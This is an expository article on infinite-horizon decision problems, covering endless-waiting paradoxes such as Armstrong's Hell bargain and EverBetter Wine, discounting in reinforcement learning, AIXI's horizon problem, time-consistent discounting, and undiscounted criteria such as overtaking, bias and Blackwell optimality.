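Nicholas Weininger, replying to Bertram, argues that the case for endless waiting requires suffering to add up without limit. If people get used to Hell, so that an eternity there contains only a finite amount of suffering, there is a best day to play. For example, if freedom is worth 0 and each day in Hell is half as bad as the day before, the best day to play is day 1. If each day is 99% as bad as the day before, it is day 6, and at 99.99% it is day 13. These examples fit Weininger's guess that people who get used to Hell more slowly should wait longer. A discount factor would reduce the weight of later days in the same way.

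### Wine and numbers

Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes off, so there is a best time to drink it. The philosopher John Pollock, in a 1983 passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asks when we should drink it. An immortal drinker has no best time to open the bottle, but never opening it gives no pleasure.

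The passage does not specify whether the wine improves without limit or approaches a ceiling. The bottle is equivalent to the unbounded button in the first case and to a bounded one in the second, where a patient drinker can get a glass as close to the ceiling as she likes by waiting long enough. In either case, a drinker who knew she had thirty years to live would have a best time to open the bottle, at the end of those years.

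The same problem can arise in a single choice, without any passage of time. In an example from Armstrong's post, an all-powerful being called Omega asks you to name any natural number and gives you that much utility. Whatever number you name, a higher one would have been better. Omega also refunds any utility you lose while choosing, such as through the time it takes to specify a very long number. Without the refund, the effort of naming larger numbers might eventually outweigh the gain, and some number could be best. One commenter objects that refunds of any size reintroduce unbounded utility, and prefers to assume that choosing loses no utility.

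Armstrong then puts a ceiling on the prize. You name any real number r above 0 and receive 1 − r. This is equivalent to the earlier problem of naming a number below 1 and receiving it. No choice is best, because r/2 always beats r. Armstrong uses this example to argue that the difficulty comes from having unlimited options, not unlimited utility.

Another commenter shows that an agent can lack a best choice even when there are only two possible outcomes. You name a number n, and go to Hell with probability 1/n and to Heaven otherwise. If Heaven is worth 1 and Hell 0, naming n is worth 1 − 1/n, which is the previous problem with r = 1/n. A larger n always raises the chance of Heaven. A reply suggests that such an agent might not care about the difference between two sufficiently small risks of Hell. That would give it a best choice, but it would also violate the standard axioms of expected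 utility, under which any reduction in the chance of a worse outcome is an improvement.

If Ms C plays on day t, her chance of escape is the same as the chance of Heaven for someone who names t + 1. To match someone who names 366, she has to play on day 365, after 364 days in Hell. The person who names a number gets those odds immediately, and cannot end up with nothing merely by putting off the choice, because the problem does not let them delay for ever.

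### Tripling the stake

In the devil's offer, the prize stays the same while the chance of winning it rises. In the coin gamble described earlier, heads triples the gambler's winnings and tails leaves her with nothing, so each further flip triples the prize but halves her chance of winning it.

One more flip raises her expected winnings by half, however much she already holds. If she plans to stop after twenty heads, her expected winnings are about 3,325 units, but her chance of winning anything is less than one in a million.

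If she never stops, her certain ruin also comes quickly, since the first tails arrives on the second flip on average. An agent that keeps waiting at a button, by contrast, never loses the chance to press it.

Planning to stop after n heads and planning never to stop lead to the same result unless the first n flips all come up heads. For n = 20, the chance of that is about one in a million. The first plan's entire expected value comes from that case, in which it pays nearly 3.5 billion units. The gamble lacks continuity at infinity because the payments grow faster than the chance of receiving them shrinks.

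### The problems compared

In the table, both versions of the devil's offer are valued by the chance of escaping Hell, with escape counted as 1 and failure as 0. This ignores the days spent waiting in Hell. If the measure is instead Ms C's expected long-run average reward per day, with +1 for a day in Heaven and −1 for a day in Hell, the supremum in Gracely's version is still 1, but never playing is worth −1 rather than 0.

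| Problem | Choice | Is utility bounded above? | Supremum | Value of never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's Hell and Heaven | step by step | no | infinite | minus infinity |
| Bank another day in Heaven, or cash in | step by step | no | infinite | 0 |
| The same, with each addition halved | step by step | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Satan's apple, with expulsion costing 10 | once or step by step | yes | 1 | −9 |
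| Gracely's devil's offer | step by step | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Devil's offer with coins | step by step | yes | 1 | 0 |
| EverBetter Wine, improving without limit | step by step | no | infinite | 0 |
| EverBetter Wine, approaching a ceiling | step by step | yes | the ceiling | 0 |
| Name a natural number | once | no | infinite | no such option |
| Name r above 0, receive 1 − r | once | yes | 1 | no such option |
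| Name n, Hell with probability 1/n | once | yes | 1 | no such option |
| Tripling gamble | step by step | no | infinite | 0, with probability 1 |

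## Discounting as the answer

The usual solution is to discount future rewards. If rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions, as in the case Derman considered, an agent with γ below 1 always has an optimal stationary policy, even with infinitely many states. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff et al., 2019) credits Bellman and Dreyfus with proving in 1959 that a single policy can have the highest value from every state.

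### How the proof works

The proof depends on how the Bellman equation changes a wrong guess. Suppose the cyclist from the first example will cycle to work forever, with γ = 0.9, and two friends guess what the bicycle is worth. One guesses 0 and the other 100, whether the bicycle is sound or worn. Each friend then uses value iteration, applying the Bellman equation to the guesses repeatedly.

| Passes | First friend (sound, worn) | Second friend (sound, worn) | Gap |
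|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 93, 91 | 90 |
| 2 | 5.25, 2.7 | 86.25, 83.7 | 81 |
| 3 | 7.15, 4.73 | 80.05, 77.63 | 72.9 |

Each pass multiplies the gap by 0.9. After 100 passes the gap is below 0.003, and both friends get about 24.49 for a sound bicycle and 22.04 for a worn one.

The gap shrinks in any such problem. The friends use the same rewards and the same chances of each next state, so their figures for an action differ only because they value the next state differently. If their guesses are never more than d apart, their averages over next states are at most d apart, and discounting reduces this to γd. Picking the best action cannot widen the gap, because if every figure on one list is within γd of the matching figure on the other, the highest figures on the two lists are also within γd of each other. Mathematicians call a calculation that shrinks distances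 this way a contraction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives bounded rewards and γ < 1 as the conditions for it.

The equation therefore has only one bounded solution, because a pass would leave any two solutions unchanged but would also have to bring them closer together. Value iteration thus converges to the correct values from any bounded first guess, whereas in the free-waiting problem without discounting it could stay at 5 for ever.

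With finitely many actions, the agent can now build a policy by taking, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the equation. This policy preserves the value at every step, which was not enough for the undiscounted agent. With discounting, whatever the agent has not collected after n steps has a weight of γⁿ. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, this uncollected part is at most γⁿM/(1 − γ), which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the agent collects the full value in the limit.

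*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives another proof that an optimal policy exists, one that shows more directly what goes wrong without discounting. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and finitely many actions and observations. Value is then continuous at infinity, because two policies that agree for the first n steps differ in value by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is less than 0.0003 for γ = 0.9 and n = 100.

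Suppose a list of policies has values that approach the supremum. The agent has only finitely many ways to behave at the first step, so infinitely many policies on the list must agree there. Infinitely many of those must also agree at the second step, and so on. The choices agreed on at each step form a policy, and for any n, infinitely many policies on the list match it for the first n steps. By continuity, its value is the supremum, so it is optimal. For the bounded button without discounting, the same construction gives the policy of never pressing, but continuity fails and that policy has value 0.

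The second proof works for any weights with a finite sum, not just powers of γ. It also works when γ is 1 if the rewards still available approach zero over time whatever the agent does. Lattimore and Hutter warn that without some such condition, there may not even be an ε-optimal policy.

### When a discounting agent stops

Pressing the unbounded button at step t is worth t × γᵗ. Waiting one more step raises the reward from t to t + 1 but multiplies its weight by γ, so waiting is better only while (t + 1)γ > t, or equivalently t < γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 that limit is 9, so steps 9 and 10 tie as the best times to press, each worth about 3.49. For γ = 0.99 the best steps are 99 and 100, each worth about 36.6. The rewards here are unbounded, so the theorem does not apply, but t × γᵗ still has a maximum because it eventually falls towards 0.

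Discounting also solves the training problem. Training for n steps and then earning n per step forever is worth nγⁿ/(1 − γ). This is highest at the same n as in the button problem, so an agent with γ = 0.9 trains for 9 or 10 steps.

In Armstrong's bargain, someone who leaves after n days has n days at −1 followed by 2n days at +1. The discounted total is

(−1 + 2γⁿ − γ³ⁿ)/(1 − γ).

If we write x for γⁿ, the part that varies is 2x − x³, which is greatest when x = √(2/3), or about 0.816. The best n is therefore the number of days it takes a reward's weight to fall to about 0.816, which is about 20 days for γ = 0.99 and 203 for γ = 0.999.

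A sufficiently impatient agent refuses God's first offer. One day in Hell followed by two in Heaven is worth −1 + γ + γ², which is positive only if γ is above about 0.618. For n days in Hell followed by 2n in Heaven, the total is positive only if γⁿ is above that threshold. Since γⁿ is never greater than γ, an agent whose γ is at or below the threshold gains nothing by accepting any number of days.

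| Discount factor | Button paying t | Button paying 1 − (1/2)ᵗ | Leave Hell after | Value of never leaving Hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | step 9 or 10 | step 3 | 2 days | −10 |
| γ = 0.99 | step 99 or 100 | step 6 | 20 days | −100 |
| γ = 0.999 | step 999 or 1,000 | step 9 | 203 days | −1,000 |

The choice of discount factor γ determines the stopping time. Nothing in Armstrong's story favours leaving after 20 days over leaving after 203. An agent with γ = 0.999 values the 20-day plan at 18.6 and the 203-day plan at 88.7, while an agent with γ = 0.99 values the 203-day plan at −74, much worse than refusing at the start.

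The best time to leave Hell gets later without limit as γ approaches 1. For γ = 0.999999, it is after about 202,700 days, or 555 years. The best policies therefore approach never leaving, which is the worst policy at every value of γ above 0.618. Because the best policy keeps changing as γ approaches 1, no policy is Blackwell optimal. Someone who cares about the undiscounted total, and uses γ only to get a definite answer, has no best γ to choose, since some higher γ always leads to a better total.

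### Payments that outrun the discount

If the button pays 2ᵗ instead of t, an agent with γ = 0.9 again has no best time to press. The discounted payment is 1.8ᵗ, which is about 357 at step 10 and over 127,000 at step 20. An optimal policy exists only if γ is 1/2 or less. Below 1/2 the agent should press at the first opportunity, and at exactly 1/2 every pressing time is equally good, so no γ makes a later time uniquely best.

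The tripling gamble behaves similarly. Each additional planned flip raises the expected winnings by half, so with γ = 0.9 per flip their discounted value still grows by 35%. The agent has a reason to stop only if γ is below 2/3, and then it should not flip at all.

Discounting also doesn't help when choices involve no delay. An agent that must name a number below 1 and immediately receives that number as its reward has no best choice at any γ. But discounting can help in some problems with infinitely many actions. In the earlier dial problem, a lower setting made the agent more likely to end up in the free state but also made it wait longer. Discounting gives early losses more weight, so there is now a best steady setting, the square root of (1 − γ)/γ. This is about 0.33 for γ = 0.9, 0.10 for γ = 0.99 and 0.03 for γ = 0.999.

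Naik and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which arises with bounded rewards and any γ. Many programs cannot store a separate action for every state, so they can carry out only some policies. Suppose a program must take the same action in two rooms and can never leave the room it starts in. Turning left gives a reward of 1 at every step in the first room and 0 in the second, and turning right does the reverse. With γ = 0.9, always turning left has a discounted return of 10 from the first room and 0 from the second, and the returns are reversed for always turning right. Neither policy is best from both rooms. The policy that is best from both turns left in the first room and right in the second, which this program cannot do.

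One could rank the policies by their value from the program's starting state. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the early part of a run that never ends, and recommend average reward instead. Their objection matters for large learning programs but doesn't affect the button or the bargain, which have a single starting state.

### A constant chance of surviving

The choice of γ is not arbitrary if γ represents a constant chance that the process continues. If the unbounded button has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, the expected undiscounted reward for planning to press at step t is t × 0.99ᵗ. The best plan is to press at step 99 or 100, as it was for the agent with γ = 0.99. This agent stops waiting because it is less likely to receive later rewards, not because it values them less.

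This reading requires the chance of survival to be the same at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent must also be indifferent to what happens after the end, as Lattimore and Hutter note. A machine that wears out, or one that lasts longer if its owner looks after it, does not have a constant γ. In Armstrong's bargain, the person is already dead and God's promise carries no risk, so the chance of survival gives γ = 1 and the problem remains.

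Even slight doubt about the danger can bring the problem back. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its button has a 10% chance of breaking at each step, and 1% sure that it will never break. Planning to press at step t is then worth

t × (0.99 × 0.9ᵗ + 0.01).

This rises to about 3.55 at step 10 and then falls for a time. But the second part keeps growing by 0.01 a step, so from step 356 the total is above its earlier peak and rises forever. The agent again has no best time to press, because there is some chance that nothing will ever stop it.

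The danger may also depend on the agent's own behaviour. Marcus Hutter, Lattimore's co-author, observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how good its outputs are. It is then more accurate to model shutdown as a possible next state. Lattimore and Hutter report a more general view from earlier work by Shane Legg and Hutter, that an explicit discount is unnecessary because a model of the environment can already include the risks of delay. Discounting for risks already in the model would count them twice.

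### Immortal agents

Hutter encountered the problem while designing a universal agent, meant to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. His agent, AIXI, considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no computer can run AIXI, or even approximate it to any desired accuracy. AIXI's definition does not specify how many steps ahead to add up the rewards, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this horizon as the model's only significant arbitrary choice.

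To show why the horizon cannot be infinite, Hutter imagines an agent that earns s² days off by working s days in a row. A day of work is worth 0 and a day off is worth 1. If the agent lives for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. Switching back and forth would be worse, since alternating two days of work with four days off gives a holiday on only two days in three. If the agent lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. As in the training problem, an agent that takes the limit of these plans works for ever and receives no reward.

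*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives this example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent never takes a day off. Hutter had already used the example, without the phrase, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000). In *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), he refers readers to section 5.7 of his 2005 book for the remark and illustrates it with another button whose reward is bounded, which gives a reward of (k − 1)/k at step k. "Lazy" is a better description of an agent that never presses this button.

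The working agent can resume work after stopping, just as Ross's climbing agent can resume climbing. If it works for 1 day and takes 1 off, works for 2 and takes 4 off, works for 3 and takes 9 off, and so on, its average reward approaches 1 per day, the highest average possible. Good plans for an endless life therefore exist in this example, but the agent misses them because it copies plans made for longer and longer finite lives.

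Discounting removes the limit, but Hutter thinks the arbitrariness remains. "Every damping introduces a time scale", he writes, and letting γ approach 1 causes the same problems as letting the lifetime go to infinity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) measures an agent's time scale by the number of steps that carry all but a small fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 1%, the time scale is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 for γ = 0.99, however old the agent is. Hutter points out that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking 5 moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

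One alternative is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. If the reward at step k has a weight of 1/k², an agent at step 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead. Hutter compares this to people, who seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. The weights have a finite sum, so bounded rewards still guarantee an optimal policy. But the weights fall more slowly than powers of γ, so unbounded rewards can rule out an optimal policy while growing more slowly. For example, if pressing a button at step t gives a reward of t³, there is a best time to press it at any γ below 1, but with weights of 1/t² the discounted reward is t, so pressing later is always better.

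Looking further ahead also makes learning harder. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) showed that when rewards are weighted by powers of γ, some agent can learn to act optimally, on average over time, in every deterministic environment that a computer can simulate, though no computer could run that agent. They also showed that no agent can do this when the weights are 1/(k(k + 1)), which make the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses powers of γ and extends its results to weights that fall faster, so it avoids growing horizons.

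In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter leaves open whether any very large horizon would work or whether the choice of horizon will prove to be a central problem for planning in general.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent may have an optimal plan at every step and still never carry one out. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the same numbers as Ms C's chances of leaving Hell. At each step the agent can take the current reward or wait for the next. It counts rewards at the present step and the next one in full, and ignores everything later. At the first step its best plan is to wait once and then take 2/3. But at the second step it also counts the reward of 3/4, so it changes its plan and waits again. It does the same at every later step, so it never receives a reward.

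An agent that discounts by γ = 0.9 takes the reward of 3/4, and one with γ = 0.99 takes either 9/10 or 10/11, which it values equally. Each can choose its stopping time at the start and will have no reason to change it later. The agent that looks only two steps ahead would also stop at 3/4 if it gave the next step a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, because 0.9 × 4/5 is 0.72, which is less than 3/4. Its short lookahead therefore does not cause its failure by itself.

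Economists call an agent time-consistent if it never wants to abandon a plan just because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different set of weights at every age, and show that it is time-consistent in every environment if and only if the relative weight of any two future dates never changes. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number is allowed, because it doesn't change how the agent ranks policies.

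If the relative weight of two rewards changes over time, an agent can be given a choice on which it will reverse its preference. Suppose an agent now gives a reward in June 60% of the weight of a reward in May, but by April will give it 80%. Given a choice between 0.7 units in May and 1 unit in June, it now prefers May, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, but in April it will prefer June, because 0.7 is less than 0.8.

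Many models make a reward's weight depend only on how far away it is. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that an agent with such weights is sure to be time-consistent only if the weights are powers of a fixed number γ. Two rewards that are 5 and 6 steps away today will be 4 and 5 steps away tomorrow. Their relative weight can stay the same only if each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number.

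People often don't seem to discount this way. Lattimore and Hutter cite an experiment in which many people preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward n weeks away might have a weight of 1/(1 + n), produces this reversal. $50 three weeks away counts as $12.50, less than $20 now. When the $20 is three years away, waiting another three weeks hardly changes the weight, so the $50 has the higher discounted value.

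If the weights belong to dates instead of delays, weights other than powers of γ can also be time-consistent. An agent that counts every reward before step 1,000 in full and none afterwards is time-consistent, and so is an agent that gives step k a weight of 1/k². Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, judged by the agent's first set of weights, is no greater than the sum of the changes in its weights up to a given time, plus the small amount still at stake after that time. Rounding errors therefore cannot do as much harm as the endless waiting in their example.

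An agent that knows its preferences will change can try to restrict its future choices. It can also treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that no single self would want to abandon if the others kept to it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a plan always exists under their assumptions. The two-step agent in the example has two such plans. Under one, it takes the reward at any odd step and waits at any even step, so it gets 1/2. Under the other, it does the opposite and gets 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a single answer as another reason to use time-consistent weights from the start.

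### Discount factors in current practice

Reinforcement learning textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still present γ < 1 as necessary for tasks with no last step. Practitioners also choose γ for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a lower γ generally makes training large neural networks more stable, even when the real objective is undiscounted.

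Nearly all frameworks for training large language models now use γ = 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The total reward stays finite because each episode ends after a limited number of steps, and often the only reward is a score for the final answer. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) point out that most convergence proofs for the standard training methods assume γ < 1, and they supply an analysis for γ = 1.

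A limit on the number of steps guarantees a best policy, by backward induction, but the limit can determine when the agent stops, just as γ does. For example, an undiscounted agent with 200 steps should wait until step 200 to press the unbounded button. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, an agent with γ = 1 has no incentive to finish early. Setting γ < 1 makes a longer answer worth less. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to encourage shorter answers, in a model that also has a last step.

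In an experiment in *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses by the paper's estimate. Training with a smaller γ reduced the number of guesses to near that figure. Researchers whose training method could not reward speed in this way had instead adjusted the maximum number of turns.

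## Ranking endless futures without discounting

A discounting agent has a best time to press the button, but that time depends on γ, which the problem often doesn't specify. An agent can instead weight every step equally and compare how two reward totals grow over time, rather than comparing their final sums. It can do this even when both totals are infinite.

There are several ways to compare two policies without discounting, and they can give different rankings. In the definitions below, D(T) is the first policy's lead after T steps, which is its expected total reward so far minus the second policy's. This lead may never settle at one value as T grows, so the definitions use its lower limit, written lim inf. The lower limit of a sequence is the lowest level it keeps returning to or approaching. For example, the lower limit of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on is 0.

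### Long-run average reward

Under the average-reward criterion, the first policy is at least as good as the second if, as T grows,

lim inf D(T)/T ≥ 0.

In other words, its lead per step must not stay below zero in the long run. If each policy's reward per step settles at a fixed value, called its gain, the policy with the higher gain is better.

Dividing a fixed lead in total reward by T shrinks it to zero as T grows, so the lead doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose one policy goes straight to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while another wastes a million steps first. The second policy has averaged 0.5 after two million steps and 0.99 after a hundred million, and its average approaches 1. Both policies therefore have a gain of 1 and rank equal. By this criterion, an agent that has just wasted a million steps has no reason to avoid wasting another million. If it decides afresh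 each time, it can keep delaying forever, like the free-waiting agent, and never earn any reward.

Armstrong's bargain has optimal policies under average reward, but only because so many policies tie. Everyone who leaves Hell ends up in Purgatory and averages 0 a day, so refusing the first offer is as good as leaving after 1,000 days. Only staying for ever is worse, at −1 a day. With the unbounded button, even never pressing it is optimal, because a single reward of any size averages 0 over an endless future.

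Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, give a medical reason to want more than this. When doctors plan treatment, they care about the patient's condition along the way as well as whether the patient survives to discharge.

The average reward may also fail to converge. Suppose an agent can choose to receive a reward of 1 or 0 at every step, and it chooses 1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Its average so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so one has to decide whether to value the policy at the lower figure or the upper one. In a finite MDP, this choice makes no difference to stationary policies, because their averages always converge.

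### Running totals

The overtaking criterion leaves out the division by T. The first policy is at least as good as the second if

lim inf D(T) ≥ 0,

so a policy that is ahead from some step onwards ranks above the one it has passed. The policy that goes straight to the paying state is a million units ahead of the wasteful one from step 1,000,000 onwards, so it is better.

This is the comparison of running totals that ranked the lengths of training, where every length is overtaken by the next. But a best policy can be missing in much simpler problems. Adam Jonsson, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, adapts an example that Denardo and Miller published in 1968. The agent makes one choice, at the start. It can take 2 units, and its later rewards are then 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Or it can take c units, and its later rewards are then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The two streams of reward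 are

2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

With c = 0.5, the running totals are as follows.

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 first | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Take c first | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Lead of taking 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The lead is 2 − c after every odd step and −c after every even step. If c is between 0 and 2, the first is positive and the second negative, so the lead alternates between the two choices forever. Neither choice is at least as good as the other, so there is no overtaking-optimal policy. The problem has only three states and two actions, and its rewards are bounded. Unlike in the button problem, no policy is beaten by a better one, but the criterion cannot rank the only two candidates. Jonsson adds that random transitions do not remove the difficulty, and cites a counterexample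 by Nowak and Vega-Amaya.

A weaker definition asks only that no other policy overtakes the optimal one. Both choices are then optimal whenever c is between 0 and 2. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) applies this definition to an agent that wants to reach a target state and knows that it has a long time but not how long. Suppose one policy gives a 1/2 chance of arriving at every step. Another gives no chance at the first step, 7/8 at the second and none at the third, then repeats. After one step, the chance of having arrived is 1/2 under the first policy and 0 under the second. After two steps, it is 3/4 and 7/8, and after three it is 7/8 under both. The lead changes in the same way in every three-step cycle, so neither policy overtakes the other.

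Even under the weaker definition, some finite MDPs have no optimal policy, because each policy is overtaken by another. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues built their example from specially chosen probabilities, but they also show that if the transition probabilities are drawn at random, there is a stationary policy that overtakes every other stationary policy.

Arthur Veinott proposed a way out of the alternating example in 1966, which was to average the leads themselves. Under this average-overtaking criterion, the first policy is at least as good as the second if

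lim inf (D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T))/T ≥ 0.

The expression inside the limit is the agent's expected lead if the process is equally likely to end at each of the first T steps. In the alternating example, half the leads are 2 − c and half are −c, so their average approaches 1 − c. The agent should therefore take 2 first if c < 1 and c first if c > 1, and the choices tie if c = 1.

This criterion still counts the wasted million because the average of the leads approaches a million, whereas a single lead divided by T approaches zero.

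### Letting the discount disappear

One can also start from discounted values and let γ approach 1. Let L(γ) be the first policy's discounted value minus the second's. Under the 0-discount criterion, the first policy is at least as good if

lim inf L(γ) ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

γ can be read as the constant probability that the process survives each step. L(γ) is then the expected lead when the process stops at random, and the criterion depends on how that lead changes as stopping becomes very unlikely.

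In the alternating example, taking 2 first has the discounted value 2/(1 − γ²). Taking c first is worth c plus γ times the same amount. The difference simplifies to

L(γ) = 2/(1 + γ) − c,

which approaches 1 − c, the same figure as the average of the leads. This is no coincidence. In every finite MDP, the 0-discount and average-overtaking criteria have the same optimal policies. With infinitely many states they can part company, according to Jonsson. An average-overtaking optimal policy is always 0-discount optimal, but not the other way round.

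Many writers call the same criterion bias optimality. The name comes from a way of splitting up a discounted value that Dewanto and Gallagher trace to the statistician David Blackwell. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, when γ is close to 1,

discounted value ≈ gain/(1 − γ) + bias,

with an error that shrinks to 0. The gain is the reward per step. The bias is a fixed amount that records how good or bad the early steps were, compared with a stream that paid the gain from the start. The policy that goes straight to the paying state has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. The wasteful policy has a gain of 1 and a bias of −1,000,000. In the alternating example both choices have a gain of 1, while the biases are 1/2 for taking 2 first and c − 1/2 for taking c first.

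As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias. If the gains are equal, the policy with the higher bias ranks higher. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses bias to choose among policies that already have the highest gain. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines a bias-optimal policy as one whose shortfall from the best available discounted value shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. The wasteful policy is not bias-optimal by this definition, because its shortfall approaches a million.

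Policies can tie on bias too. Veinott's family of n-discount criteria, from 1969, breaks such ties by magnifying the difference that remains. The first policy is at least as good if

lim inf L(γ)/(1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

With n = −1, this multiplies L(γ) by 1 − γ, which removes everything except a difference in gain in the limit, so in a finite MDP the criterion has the same optimal policies as average reward. With n = 0 it is the 0-discount criterion. As n increases, smaller differences affect the ranking. When c = 1 in the alternating example, L(γ) is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0, so there is a tie at n = 0. Dividing by 1 − γ gives 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 1/2, so at n = 1 the agent should take 2 first.

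A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ₀ below 1 such that it maximises discounted value for every γ between γ₀ and 1. This definition does not involve a limit. In a finite MDP, it is equivalent to being n-discount optimal for every n. The agent doesn't have to choose a particular γ as long as it knows that γ is close enough to 1.

| Criterion | Start at once, or waste a million steps | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
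|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| Overtaking | start at once | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
| Average overtaking, 0-discount | start at once | take 2 | tie | take c |
| Blackwell | start at once | take 2 | take 2 | take c |

Blackwell optimality favours earlier reward, but only when everything else is tied. One unit of reward now, followed by nothing, has a discounted value of 1, while one unit at the next step and nothing else has a value of γ. Blackwell's criterion ranks the earlier unit higher because 1 exceeds γ at every γ below 1, whereas the 0-discount criterion ranks the two equally.

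### Five conditions on an undiscounted ranking

There might be other criteria that weight all steps alike and give different answers. Jonsson investigates this by stating five conditions, or axioms, for ranking streams of reward:

1. Raising the reward at one or more steps, and lowering it at none, makes a stream better.
2. Swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference. When the steps are generations of people, this treats all generations equally.
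3. If one stream is better than another whenever both are cut off after n steps, for every n from some point on, then the whole stream is at least as good.
4. Putting the same reward in front of two streams, and so delaying both by one step, does not change how they rank.
5. Adding the same stream to both does not change how they rank either.

Average reward fails the first condition because raising the reward at a single step does not change the average. The overtaking, average-overtaking and 0-discount criteria satisfy all five conditions.

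The conditions settle most of the alternating example. If u is the stream 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, the other stream is c followed by u. Suppose a ranking makes "c, then u" at least as good as u. By condition 4, "c, c, then u" is at least as good as "c, then u", and so at least as good as u, which is the same stream as "2, 0, then u". Conditions 2 and 5 together let us move reward from one step to another without changing a stream's worth, so "c, c, then u" is exactly as good as "2c, 0, then u". If c were below 1, condition 1 would make this worse than "2, 0, then u", a contradiction, so c must be at least 1. The same reasoning in reverse shows that if u is at least as good as "c, then u", then c is at most 1.

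A ranking that satisfies the conditions may therefore leave the choice undecided when c = 0.5, as the overtaking criterion does, but it cannot rank taking c higher. This argument relies on rewards that repeat exactly, but condition 3 extends it to streams that only approach a repeating pattern.

By Jonsson's Theorem 1, for any finite MDP and any ranking that satisfies the five conditions, a stationary policy that is optimal among stationary policies under that ranking is also average-overtaking optimal among them. The theorem does not guarantee that such a ranking has an optimal policy, and the overtaking criterion is an example of one that may have none.

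The ranking agrees with average overtaking on all streams that stationary policies can produce if it meets two more conditions. It must compare every pair of these streams, and it must not reverse when a reward changes by a vanishingly small amount. Jonsson gets the same result from conditions 1 and 5 plus a "compensation principle", under which an agent that has to wait one step for a stream is fully compensated by receiving the stream's average reward during that step. The stream 2, 0, 2, 0, ... averages 1, so c = 1 is again the point of indifference.

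No explicit ranking can satisfy the first two conditions and compare every pair of endless streams of 0s and 1s, a result Jonsson credits to Luc Lauwers. Restricting the comparison to stationary policies in finite MDPs avoids this problem because their expected rewards settle into a repeating pattern.

### Blackwell's theorem

In 1962 Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a stationary Blackwell optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that this policy has the highest long-run average reward. The alternating example therefore has a Blackwell optimal policy for every c, including values between 0 and 2, where it has no overtaking-optimal policy.

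Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof that shows what finiteness contributes. The cyclist's problem can serve as the example. With a worn bicycle, riding for ever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ). Taking the bicycle to the workshop whenever it is worn has a value of

12γ/((1 − γ)(4 + γ)).

The two values are equal when 12γ = 4 + γ, which gives γ = 4/11, or about 0.36. Below that the cyclist should keep riding the worn bicycle, and above it she should have it repaired. The values don't cross again as γ approaches 1, so repairing is Blackwell optimal.

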